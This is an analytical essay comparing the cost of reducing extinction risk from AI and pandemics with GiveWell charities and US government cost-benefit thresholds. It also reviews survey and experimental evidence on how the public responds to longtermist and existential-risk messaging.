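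Others doubted that even the early price was right. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, believed that the risk was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had estimated, given the projects actually seeking money. Alexander asked whether the movement had already reached the point where other spending would do more good, since its long-term funds reported trouble finding new things to support.

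**Work against extinction also prevents smaller disasters.** Counting this benefit lowers the cost, mostly for work on pandemics. One reader cited research into vaccine platforms, the reusable technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines, which by one estimate saved 20 million lives in a pandemic that did not threaten human extinction. However, Lifland had already used this benefit to justify choosing $1,000, so it can't be used to lower that figure again. The benefit is smaller for AI if, as Linch thought, an AI catastrophe kills either nearly everyone or nearly no one.

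The same point can favour causes that have little to do with extinction. Another commenter expected disasters, like many natural hazards, to include a few enormous ones and many smaller ones, so that most expected deaths come from catastrophes that humanity would survive. If so, a donor who counts only the living may do better to fund work on nuclear war.

**Extinction would end factory farming.** A donor who counts animals must also consider how human extinction would affect them. One commenter thought the end of farming would make preventing extinction look dramatically worse in the near term, because humans keep billions of animals in bad conditions. Alexander raised the same point to show how much such calculations leave out. He asked whether Lifland's figure for AI included the end of all animal suffering and pleasure, and whether this might reverse the sign of the result.

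Counting animals could raise or lower the value of preventing human extinction. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* accepts that animals probably have bad lives on average, so on a person-affecting view the end of all life on Earth would be an improvement. But humans also reduce the number of wild animals by taking over their habitat, and if wild animals have bad lives too, human survival may prevent more suffering than it causes. An AI that killed every human might leave the wild animals alone. Including animals changes nothing for donors who count only people, but for other donors it makes it uncertain whether reducing extinction risk does good or harm, as well as how much.

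### Lewis's estimate, and the price of a safer world

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) made a similar calculation in years of life four years before Lifland. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly at one in ten thousand a year. He also assumed that $1 billion a year would remove 1 per cent of that risk.

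With a range of values for each input, the model gave a risk reduction of about 1.3 in a million for each year's spending, worth about 330,000 years of life. The cost per year of life ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000. The mean is higher because the project achieves very little in some runs, which makes the cost per year in those runs very high. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation should use the $3,000 figure, but it is still about 40 times the $75 estimated above for bed nets.

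Lewis concluded that, on a person-affecting view, reducing extinction risk is probably not the best use of money, and he thought people should be suspicious of a calculation that showed it was. But it still compares well with what rich countries pay for health care, and he objected to dismissing the cause entirely on such views.

He also noticed that the result depends on which person-affecting view one holds. On the present-lives view, the same spending is worth less in ten years, because some of today's people will have died. If everyone who is going to exist anyway counts, most of the correction for ageing disappears. Carl Shulman objected in a comment that almost any action changes which people are conceived later, so nobody yet to be conceived will exist "anyway". Someone who holds the second view would have to care about the size of future populations, regardless of who is in them.

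The estimates become easier to compare when each is restated as the fall in extinction risk that $1 billion buys.

| Estimate | Fall in extinction risk for $1 billion | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, pandemics | 1 in 550 million | about $69 million |
| Lewis, all causes | 1 in 1 million | about $130,000 |
| Lifland, pandemics before adjustment | 1 in 830,000 | $104,167 |
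| Level at which GiveWell's charities cost the same | 1 in 36,000 | $4,500 |
| Lifland, pandemics after adjustment | 1 in 8,000 | $1,000 |
| Lifland, AI | 1 in 3,000 | $375 |

The first row comes from *Paper summary*, which condenses Hilary Greaves and MacAskill's argument for strong longtermism. They estimated that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the chance of extinction within a century by about 1 in 2.2 million. Lifland assumed that the same sum would remove 1 per cent of the risk, but his unadjusted cost per life is 660 times lower because he put the risk at 3 per cent. If Greaves and MacAskill also assumed that the money would remove 1 per cent of the risk, their estimate implies a risk of about 1 in 22,000. They could use such a cautious figure because their case depends on the number of people who might live in the future. A donor who counts only people now alive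 needs the higher risk estimate to make the case for spending.

Lewis's estimate and Lifland's estimate for AI differ by a factor of about 350, almost all of which comes from two guesses. Lifland assumed that the risk was ten times higher and that removing 1 per cent of it would cost about 33 times less. Neither guess involves population ethics. Lewis had called his own numbers conservative by the standards of people who work on the far future, and expected that anyone who changed them tenfold would mostly be disagreeing about facts.

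Commenters on Lewis's post showed how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. One had calculated in 2017 that $1 billion might remove 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk from AI, which gives $125 per life. Another had helped to build a model that gave about £2 per year of healthy life, but now thought this figure at least 10 to 100 times too low. The model assumed a 7 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2050, probably taken from a conference survey, and £50,000 for a year of a researcher's time.

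### Later models

*Causes and uncertainty*, a 2023 series of reports from the think tank Rethink Priorities, is the most systematic attempt since then to compare causes. It includes a model that tests existential risk work without counting the far future. The model gives this work more value than the present-lives view does, because it counts everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. It compares twelve hypothetical projects, costing $100 million each, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, and with campaigns for animals. The projects differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how far a success reduces the risk.

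The analysts estimated that the malaria charity saved about 19 years of healthy life for each $1,000. The existential risk project with the most cautious assumptions saved about 13 years. It had a 20 per cent chance of having any effect, and a 45 per cent chance of raising the risk if it did. A project with much more hopeful assumptions, a 90 per cent chance of an effect and a 90 per cent chance that any effect would be good, saved about 374 years. That project cut the risk by about 1 in 3,000 for each $1 billion, the same rate as in Lifland's estimate for AI. To do ten times as much good as the malaria charity, a project had to cut the risk by about 1 in 6,700 for each $1 billion. Cage-free hen campaigns saved the equivalent of about 1,130 human years at Rethink Priorities' own moral weights, and 73 at much lower ones. Only projects that the analysts classed as implausible did clearly better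 than the hen campaigns at the higher weights.

They also considered donors who dislike risk. A donor who dislikes the chance that her money will do nothing or do harm should avoid any project with a 45 per cent chance of backfiring, because even a slight aversion makes its value negative. Projects very likely to help remain worthwhile, though most of the plausible ones then come within a factor of ten of the malaria charity. A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world should instead value existential risk work more highly than the plain averages suggest. Counting only people now alive doesn't determine which attitude a donor should take.

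The project led to a software tool that shows users a range of results based on their own assumptions about global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Using it, Rethink Priorities (2023) found that much of the expected value of even simple short-term projects comes from unlikely combinations of extreme values. A project's average result can therefore look impressive even when most of its possible results are poor.

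Karnofsky made a related argument in 2011, when he was at GiveWell. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* argues that donors should adjust a rough estimate towards what they already believe about charities in general, and adjust it more when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose a donor believes that a promising charity typically saves a life for $50,000, give or take a factor of three, and thinks that the $375 estimate for AI safety could be wrong by a factor of ten. Combining the two by the standard statistical rule gives about $19,000. If she starts from $5,000 instead, she gets about $3,000, and AI safety stays ahead of bed nets. Her general view of charities therefore affects the ranking more than anything in Lifland's table does.

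Rethink Priorities has also launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides each donation among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks after modelling donors' uncertainty about moral weights, risk and AI. Alexander thought that most people who already split their giving do so for a similar reason, to give each of several moral outlooks a share, and that they have seldom worked out that one cause is the better buy.

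### Donors and people choosing careers

For a donor who counts only people now alive, AI safety can still rank above bed nets if three conditions hold: the risk is near 10 per cent, it falls within the next few decades, and her money pays for something close to the best projects available. The third is the most doubtful. At the costs Lewis estimates, she should give to the malaria charity, but nobody has measured what it costs to reduce extinction risk, so she has to decide how far to trust a guess. The case for pandemic prevention is weaker, because it came out ahead only after Lifland's hundredfold adjustment. Ben thought that valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one would probably be enough to make existential risk the top priority. That multiple is far below the one implied by MacAskill's lowest estimate of the number of future people, but it still requires some concern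 for people who are not yet alive.

Lifland noted that some people might be unusually good fits for AI safety research, while others might have little to contribute there and could do more by earning money and donating it. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the value of a career in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of doom. Preventing one is worth 8,000 present lives, which the post values at $40 million because GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000. In a simple model with steady returns, one more person in the field prevents 10 microdooms. In a model with logarithmic returns, the figure is 49, but it would fall to about 5 if the field were ten times larger.

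Averting even 5 microdooms, a five-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction, would save 40,000 lives in expectation, which few people could match by donating. But the post assumes an AI risk above 20 per cent, and its estimate for people already in the field supposes that 350 of them were together cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. If that is off by a factor of a hundred, so is the estimated value of a career. One critic replied that GiveWell's staff often find unwarranted optimism in their calculations even for health charities, whose results they can check, and that nobody can yet check the results of AI safety work this way.

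The cost estimates for donors offer a rough check. Suppose a woman could work in AI safety for 40 years, costing her employers $150,000 a year, or $6 million in all, and that she achieves as much as the same money would elsewhere in the field. At Lifland's price of $375 per life, she saves 16,000 people. At Lewis's price of about $130,000, she saves about 46. If she stays in her present job and gives $10,000 a year to GiveWell's charities for 40 years, she saves about 89. So the career change is either far better than donating or about half as good, depending on the price of reducing the risk.

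Yglesias argued that a typical person's efforts to reduce the risk from AI would bring rapidly diminishing returns, and that society should do more about it whatever one thinks of the far future. Lifland agreed that society should do more, but replied that advising an individual to build a career on these risks may still require some concern for future people. Yglesias found the movement's focus on careers a little eccentric, since most people are too old to be choosing a career, but he conceded that his argument didn't apply to people who are choosing one.

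## What governments would spend on ordinary cost-benefit grounds

Yglesias's view that society should do more about these risks, whatever one thinks of the far future, is mainly about governments. Governments already put a price on preventing deaths, and it is much higher than GiveWell's. This price, the value of a statistical life, is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death among its citizens. Economists estimate it from what people give up to avoid small risks. Suppose each of 10,000 workers would accept $700 a year less for a job that lowers their yearly chance of dying by one in 10,000. Together they would give up $7 million a year to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for these workers is $7 million.

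Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Thorstad and Barrett, eds., 2025). They report that American agencies mostly use wage studies to estimate the value of a statistical life, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

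Even the bottom of that range is over 1,500 times the $4,500 it costs GiveWell's charities to save a life. The American figure reflects what people on American incomes will pay for their own safety, whereas GiveWell looks for the places where saving a life costs least. The gap is smaller for a worldwide catastrophe, because a US agency counts only American lives and a malaria donor counts everyone's. According to the newsletter that Ben quoted beneath Lifland's post, cutting existential risk by one percentage point passes a US government test if it costs less than $16.5 trillion, with each American life valued at $5 million. The limit on GiveWell's terms was $234 billion, so the government test allows about 70 times as much spending.

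Shulman had already based an argument on what the US government would spend to save a life in his October 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. US agencies would spend up to $4 million to save a citizen's life, so by their own standard the death of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, and reducing the chance of it by one in a million would be worth $1.3 billion. Alexander later priced the same reduction at $30 million, using GiveWell's standard and counting the whole world. One of Shulman's examples was the American programme that tracks asteroids and comets. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a million centuries, but he reckoned that the ruin of civilisation would probably cost more than a year of GDP, so even a very unlikely disaster can justify a modest public programme.

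### The risks and the package

Shulman and Thornley define a "global catastrophe" as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the Ord estimates that Lifland used, 10 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, and add Ord's 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war within the next hundred years. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85 per cent in the next decade. Since at least five of every nine people would die, an American's chance of dying this way within ten years is about 1 per cent. They say this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, although by the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite, it is nearer eight times.

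Other estimates vary, mostly within a factor of two or three. Machine learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI, half of Ord's figure. Participants at a 2008 conference gave a median of 2 per cent for extinction through an engineered pandemic before 2100, and 10 per cent for one that kills at least a billion people. The nuclear figure has a different weakness, because a full-scale war would kill five billion people only if smoke from burning cities ruined harvests for years. One estimate of deaths from the resulting famine averages 5.5 billion, but Shulman himself expects fewer, though still billions, so the 5 per cent nuclear figure includes some wars that would not meet the chapter's definition.

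The chapter then prices a package of measures that the US government could fund for ten years.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
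| Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command | up to $10 billion |
| Research on AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. Nearly $300 billion of it is for pandemics, and they argue that the danger of another COVID-19 justifies that part without any estimate of extinction risk. One study estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad occurs about once a century, the risk is 1 per cent a year. Cutting that risk by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. A rate based on one or two past events is uncertain, but the case for the AI research has no such record and depends on forecasts. The AI research is also a very small part of the total.

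### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package would cut the risk of global catastrophe in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 deaths in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
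4. The government pays now and the benefit is assumed to arrive only after ten years, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The package is therefore worth $646 billion and costs $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion. The benefits would exceed the cost even if only Americans alive today were counted.

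These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction. With that figure, the Department of Transportation's value of $11.8 million per life saved and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. The cautious estimate leaves a much smaller margin if it uses health economists' values for a year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, the package is worth $412 billion, which only just covers its cost. At the often-quoted $50,000, the package as a whole costs more than it is worth, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of its measures would still be worth funding.

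The 0.1 percentage point figure is a judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. To break even on the cautious assumptions, it would need to do so in only about one in 1,600. If the decade's risk really is 1.85 per cent, that means removing about a thirtieth of it, which seems achievable. If the risk is a tenth as large, the package has to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe.

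Ord raised a different problem in the comments on the Forum version of the chapter, which Shulman and Thornley posted in March 2023. He argued that a government should judge each part of a package separately. Suppose half the money achieved three-quarters of the reduction in risk. On the cautious figures, the first $200 billion would be worth about $485 billion and the second only about $160 billion, so the government should spend only the first half. Ord also noted that officials usually distrust cost-benefit analyses that depend on speculative estimates.

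Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis would have to look at each part, and said he had written a new paragraph to stress the more realistic assumptions. Under those assumptions, even the weaker half in the example returns about ten times its cost. He also noted that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high, but many of the people who make these guesses have chosen to work on the risks, so it is hard to know whether their guesses are unbiased.

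The cost-benefit case is much weaker outside the United States. Ord pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people and, he thought, a value of a statistical life about a fifth as high. The package's benefit-cost ratio would therefore be 25 times lower there, so even a ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are very hard to reach, and that relying on them makes it harder to claim that nobody needs to go beyond cost-benefit arguments. Thornley accepted this but drew some optimism from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, because protecting it was in America's interest even if it acted alone, and more so if others joined.

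### The overshoot objection

Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to be guided by the longtermist argument. The best-known version holds that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They object that this supports not only spending more on preventing catastrophes but also extreme sacrifices by people now alive for tiny reductions in risk. Suppose that a thousand future people would live for every American alive today, and that each of their lives is worth $7 million, with no discount for living later. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth about $2,300 trillion, several decades of American output, and almost any tax would be justified.

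Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do on this basis. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It could also build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, and permanently cut their residents off from the world. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks. Voters would soon remove a government that did this, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it.

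In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis, because it already justifies funding the best measures against AI and pandemics, and each further measure reduces risk by less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely this decade, and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research halves the first chance, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory halves the second. Either measure alone reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

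The example shows that returns diminish, but not that the remaining gains are small by a longtermist's standards. Reducing existential risk by a quarter of a percentage point would save 20 million present lives in expectation, and a strong longtermist would multiply that figure by a thousand or more. No estimate supports the chapter's claim that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much".

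Ord rejected the overshoot objection. He argued that many moral views imply it is especially bad for one generation to bring humanity to an end, without necessarily making extreme demands. For example, someone might feel bound to 10,000 earlier generations and refuse to be the one who breaks the chain. He also argued that valuing people equally across time does not require unlimited sacrifice, just as valuing them equally across countries does not, because a moral theory can include limits on what people must do. He cited his proposal in *The Precipice* that the world should spend at least 100 times more on existential risk than it does, and perhaps eventually 1 per cent of its output.

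Thornley answered that the objection was aimed only at the best-known longtermist argument. He accepted that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but said they give a government no way to decide how much a project must reduce risk for each $1 billion it costs. Ord's 1 per cent does set a kind of limit, since a government could fund the best projects until the money ran out. But his moral argument gives no reason to choose 1 per cent rather than 3, whereas an official can use the value of a statistical life to decide where to stop. The objection also has much less force against MacAskill's weaker longtermism, which asks for only a share of society's resources.

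Ord also disliked the word "unacceptable", because he thought elected leaders may properly act on ideals that voters do not yet share, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley agreed that arguing for future people was not undemocratic, but he objected to governments spending far more on them than citizens are willing to pay.

### What citizens would pay for future generations

Cost-benefit analysis can include some concern for the future if citizens have it. Shulman and Thornley call what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments their *altruistic willingness to pay*. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that agencies should count it. There are precedents for doing so. When the US Department of Justice required public buildings to be accessible to wheelchair users, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs even if other people would pay only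 pennies each for that access.

This matters most for what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people now alive but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. It would save very few living people, so it has almost no value on the ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such goods, which Shulman and Thornley say is enough for extensive refuges.

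On this account, longtermists should still publicly try to persuade citizens to care more about the future. But they should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens would support, even after every project that passes the cost-benefit test has funding. One reason is respect for other citizens' preferences. The other is trust, because people who suspect that longtermists would sacrifice them for the distant future will try to keep longtermists out of power. A binding commitment to this limit lets both sides gain from a policy that protects people alive today and also lowers existential risk.

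Ord doubted that this style of argument would persuade decision-makers. He thought cost-benefit tests somewhat influence civil servants making routine choices but have little effect on voters or politicians, and that many people find them boring or even repellent. Appeals to future generations can be popular, so he would use both. Thornley replied that the test was a rule for what to fund, and that advocates could give other reasons, including longtermist ones, if those helped to get the right projects funded. Ord thought this brought their views close together. Thornley's reply also means that the chapter supports the plain pitch less strongly than its subtitle, *Longtermism's Limited Role*, suggests, because campaigners may still have to mention future people to win spending that governments can justify without mentioning them.

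The chapter has received less attention since the volume came out. *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*, which searches the whole volume for new ideas that should change what longtermists do, lists the chapter without comment.

### Why a donor should not borrow the government's threshold

Lifland objected that a donor choosing among causes should not use a government's threshold, and the package illustrates his point. It costs $400 billion, and cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million people worldwide in expectation, so the cost is up to $80,000 per life. If the cut is 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000. The US government should buy the package at either price. A donor who counts only people now alive should prefer bed nets at $4,500 per life, unless she can find a part of the package much cheaper than the average.

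Funders who compare causes set a higher standard than governments for spending in rich countries. A government needs benefits only slightly greater than the cost, but Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, looks for benefits worth more than 100 times the cost when a grant mainly helps Americans, because it could spend the money on the global poor instead. Ben's newsletter calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would meet that standard, counting only benefits to Americans, if it cost less than $165 billion. Ben guesses that the first point would cost $10 billion, and if he is right, early spending would pass easily.

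A donor can also fund advocacy for the government to buy the package. Suppose $100 million of campaigning raised the chance that Congress funds it by one percentage point. At the lower estimate of five million lives, that would save 50,000 people in expectation, or one for every $2,000 donated, which is cheaper than saving a life with bed nets. Shulman and Thornley give a reason to think such campaigning is neglected. Almost everybody would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who works for one bears a large part of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit, so self-interest alone produces few campaigners.

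## What surveys and experiments show about which message people accept

In his reply to Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill said that longtermism and existential risk do about equally well with the educated general public. He was relying on message tests by Rethink Priorities.

He listed the three messages that did best. One was that the pandemic showed how devastating unforeseen events can be, so we must prepare for others that could threaten humanity's long-term future. Another was that any one threat may be unlikely in a given year, but your children or grandchildren are uncomfortably likely to face one. The last was that we should ensure a good future for our grandchildren and their descendants.

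A commenter replied that two of these, the ones about the pandemic and a threat to your children, are mainly about risk, and concluded that risk had done better. The commenter also asked for a link to the tests, but there was probably none to share, since *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, the think tank's later request for funding, lists them among projects that were mostly private commissions.

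The three messages could not have settled the argument, because none of them resembles either pitch. None mentions AI, the listener's own death or the year 30,000. Two appeal to family, which people can care about without being longtermists or fearing for their own lives. MacAskill also reported that the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk". When people judged how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last, though he thought this showed little.

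### Rethink Priorities' pilot studies

David Moss, who manages the survey team at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed testing the competing labels directly. Individual donors and Open Philanthropy paid for the work, and Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in November 2024.

One survey divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups. The first saw only names, such as "longtermism", "existential security" and "global catastrophic risk reduction". The second saw only descriptions of these ideas, and the third saw both. Respondents rated each item on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". Longtermism scored lowest in every group. Respondents also chose it most often as their least favourite and least often as their favourite.

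Global catastrophic risk reduction did at least moderately well in all three groups, and when shown without a description, it ranked just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security" did rather badly as a name. Most names scored lower than their descriptions, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, perhaps because they didn't know what the name meant. Adding an explanation did not help longtermism in the same way.

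The British study asked about 1,200 adults to rate broad movements and specific causes, each presented with a name and a description. AI safety averaged 6.00 out of 7, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated that about 70 per cent of people would choose effective giving, the next lowest item, over longtermism, and that about 78 per cent would rate AI safety above longtermism. They estimated that 61 per cent would rate AI safety above effective giving, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Longtermism also came last when respondents chose the topic they would most like to learn about. Still, its average rating was above the neutral midpoint of 4, so respondents viewed it slightly favourably on average.

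AI's high score is surprising given the tests MacAskill cited. But the questions were different, and people can approve of making AI safe while thinking governments should prepare for pandemics first.

The remaining study tested how wording changes a cause's appeal. About 1,400 US adults rated eight causes, and for each one a random half read a moderate description and the rest a more controversial one. For AI risk, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the controversial one was about threats that could lead to human extinction. The controversial descriptions were generally less popular, with large gaps for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. Pandemic preparedness was equally popular either way, even though its controversial description mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. The researchers suggested that after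 COVID-19 such talk may sound less alarmist about pandemics than about other threats. They could not tell whether people who disliked a description were reacting to the word "extinction", the mention of campaigning or the general tone.

These results support only part of Alexander's advice. They give a good reason to avoid the word "longtermism" with a general audience. But the 6.00 measures how much people like a cause called AI safety, not how they would react to being told that AI may kill them and everyone they know.

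The team also tested whether people could have guessed the results, by opening six markets about its unpublished findings on Manifold, a site where users bet on the answers to questions. The bettors were right that US respondents would prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security". They were wrong about the other four. They expected the British to like effective giving more than AI safety or pandemic preparedness, to like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction, and to be keener to learn about pandemics than about AI. The bettors' favoured answers had probabilities of between 62 and 72 per cent, so about four of the six should have been right. Six questions are too few to prove much, but all three errors about liking underestimated a cause that deals with catastrophe, and MacAskill had warned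 that it is easy to misjudge such things without testing them.

Moss and his colleagues advised readers not to change their minds too much on this evidence. The samples were big enough to detect only fairly large differences, and other descriptions might have scored differently. The description of longtermism was abstract and placed the benefits "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Moss added in a comment that people may be wary of anything that ends in "-ism". He thought some arguments against short-term thinking would probably do well, although a movement named after them might not. The studies therefore show that people are unenthusiastic about longtermism when it is presented under that name and in that one-sentence form. They did not test the case MacAskill makes in his book.

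### Whether people think extinction is far worse than near-extinction

Parfit's comparison between a war that kills nearly everybody and one that kills everybody can also be used to test whether people already think as longtermists do. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then judged whether the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent or the step from 80 per cent to extinction was worse. On the present-lives view the first step is four times as bad because it kills four times as many people, so anyone who picks the second must be counting something other than deaths.

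Other participants answered altered versions of the question. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a short reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from a partial disaster and go on to a long future. In the last, participants had to assume that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who judged the step to extinction to be the worse one.

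| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | | |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | | |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Most people who simply read the question answered as if they were counting deaths. The zebra and sterility versions suggest they did so because sympathy for the victims crowds out other considerations, although the sterility result among Americans was not statistically significant. Adding a few sentences about the long term raised the share by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. That is a large effect for so short a text, which resembles the mildest form of the longtermist pitch, but half of the British participants and most of the Americans remained unconvinced.

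Describing a very good future moved people much more. This fits the guess of a psychology professor, who had commented on Alexander's post that many people would respond better to hopeful visions than to alarm. But participants were asked to assume the good future, whereas a campaigner would have to convince people of it. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, the average respondent expected the future, if humanity survives, to be only about as good as the present.

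People also show concern for the future when asked why extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate possible reasons. The strongest were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first two concern more than the deaths of people now alive. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred a human population of a million at any one time lasting 300,000 years to a larger population that died out sooner. The researchers interpret this as a wish for humanity to continue that goes beyond concern for future people's welfare. Many members of the public therefore seem to share longtermists' feeling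 about extinction, even though they dislike the label.

### Why people who expect a risk of extinction do not put it first

The plain pitch relies on people acting once they accept that the danger is real and near. Surveys by Coleman and colleagues cast doubt on this. The median American put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5 per cent, and about three-quarters put it at 1 per cent or more, which is Nanda's minimum for AI alone. The median among 143 Chinese respondents was 15 per cent. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues for society to address, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

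Which message people accept depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. When asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median respondent wanted to spend 11 per cent of the world's income on it, more than ten times the share that would make MacAskill very happy. Support is no longer this high when people have to weigh extinction risk against hospitals and schools.

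The researchers then asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to come first. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. They tried two ways of changing people's minds:

- They asked some of 1,000 Americans to consider first a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This made the stakes of extinction clearer, and the median likelihood that people required fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But when these people had to divide limited resources between extinction and other issues, their answers hardly changed.
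- They gave others 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the practice of multiplying how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. Most of the trainees passed the practice questions. Their priorities did not change, and their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was 5 per cent, against 12 per cent among people without the training.

The second result is awkward for both sides. Longtermists ask people to multiply a small probability by an enormous loss, and Nanda asks them to take a 1 per cent chance seriously. People who had just learned to do such calculations lowered their estimate of the probability and ranked extinction no higher. But the training did not cover the trillions of people who might live in the future, so it did not test the longtermist calculation itself.

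Answers to the resource question were also unstable. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring other issues) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction), people who received no intervention averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. That gap is far larger than the effect of either intervention, and question order may explain some of it.

Surveys about AI show a similar pattern. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The think tank Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of US adults agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons opponents gave. The most common, which 36 per cent mentioned, was that other problems matter more, and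 many named climate change. Only 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. If these proportions hold for the public as a whole, about one adult in sixteen rejects the statement for that reason. Disbelief is therefore a smaller obstacle than Alexander supposed, at least when people are asked only whether they agree with a statement.

### Extinction and nearer harms in messages about AI

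Many critics of the existential risk movement have worried that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five news headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

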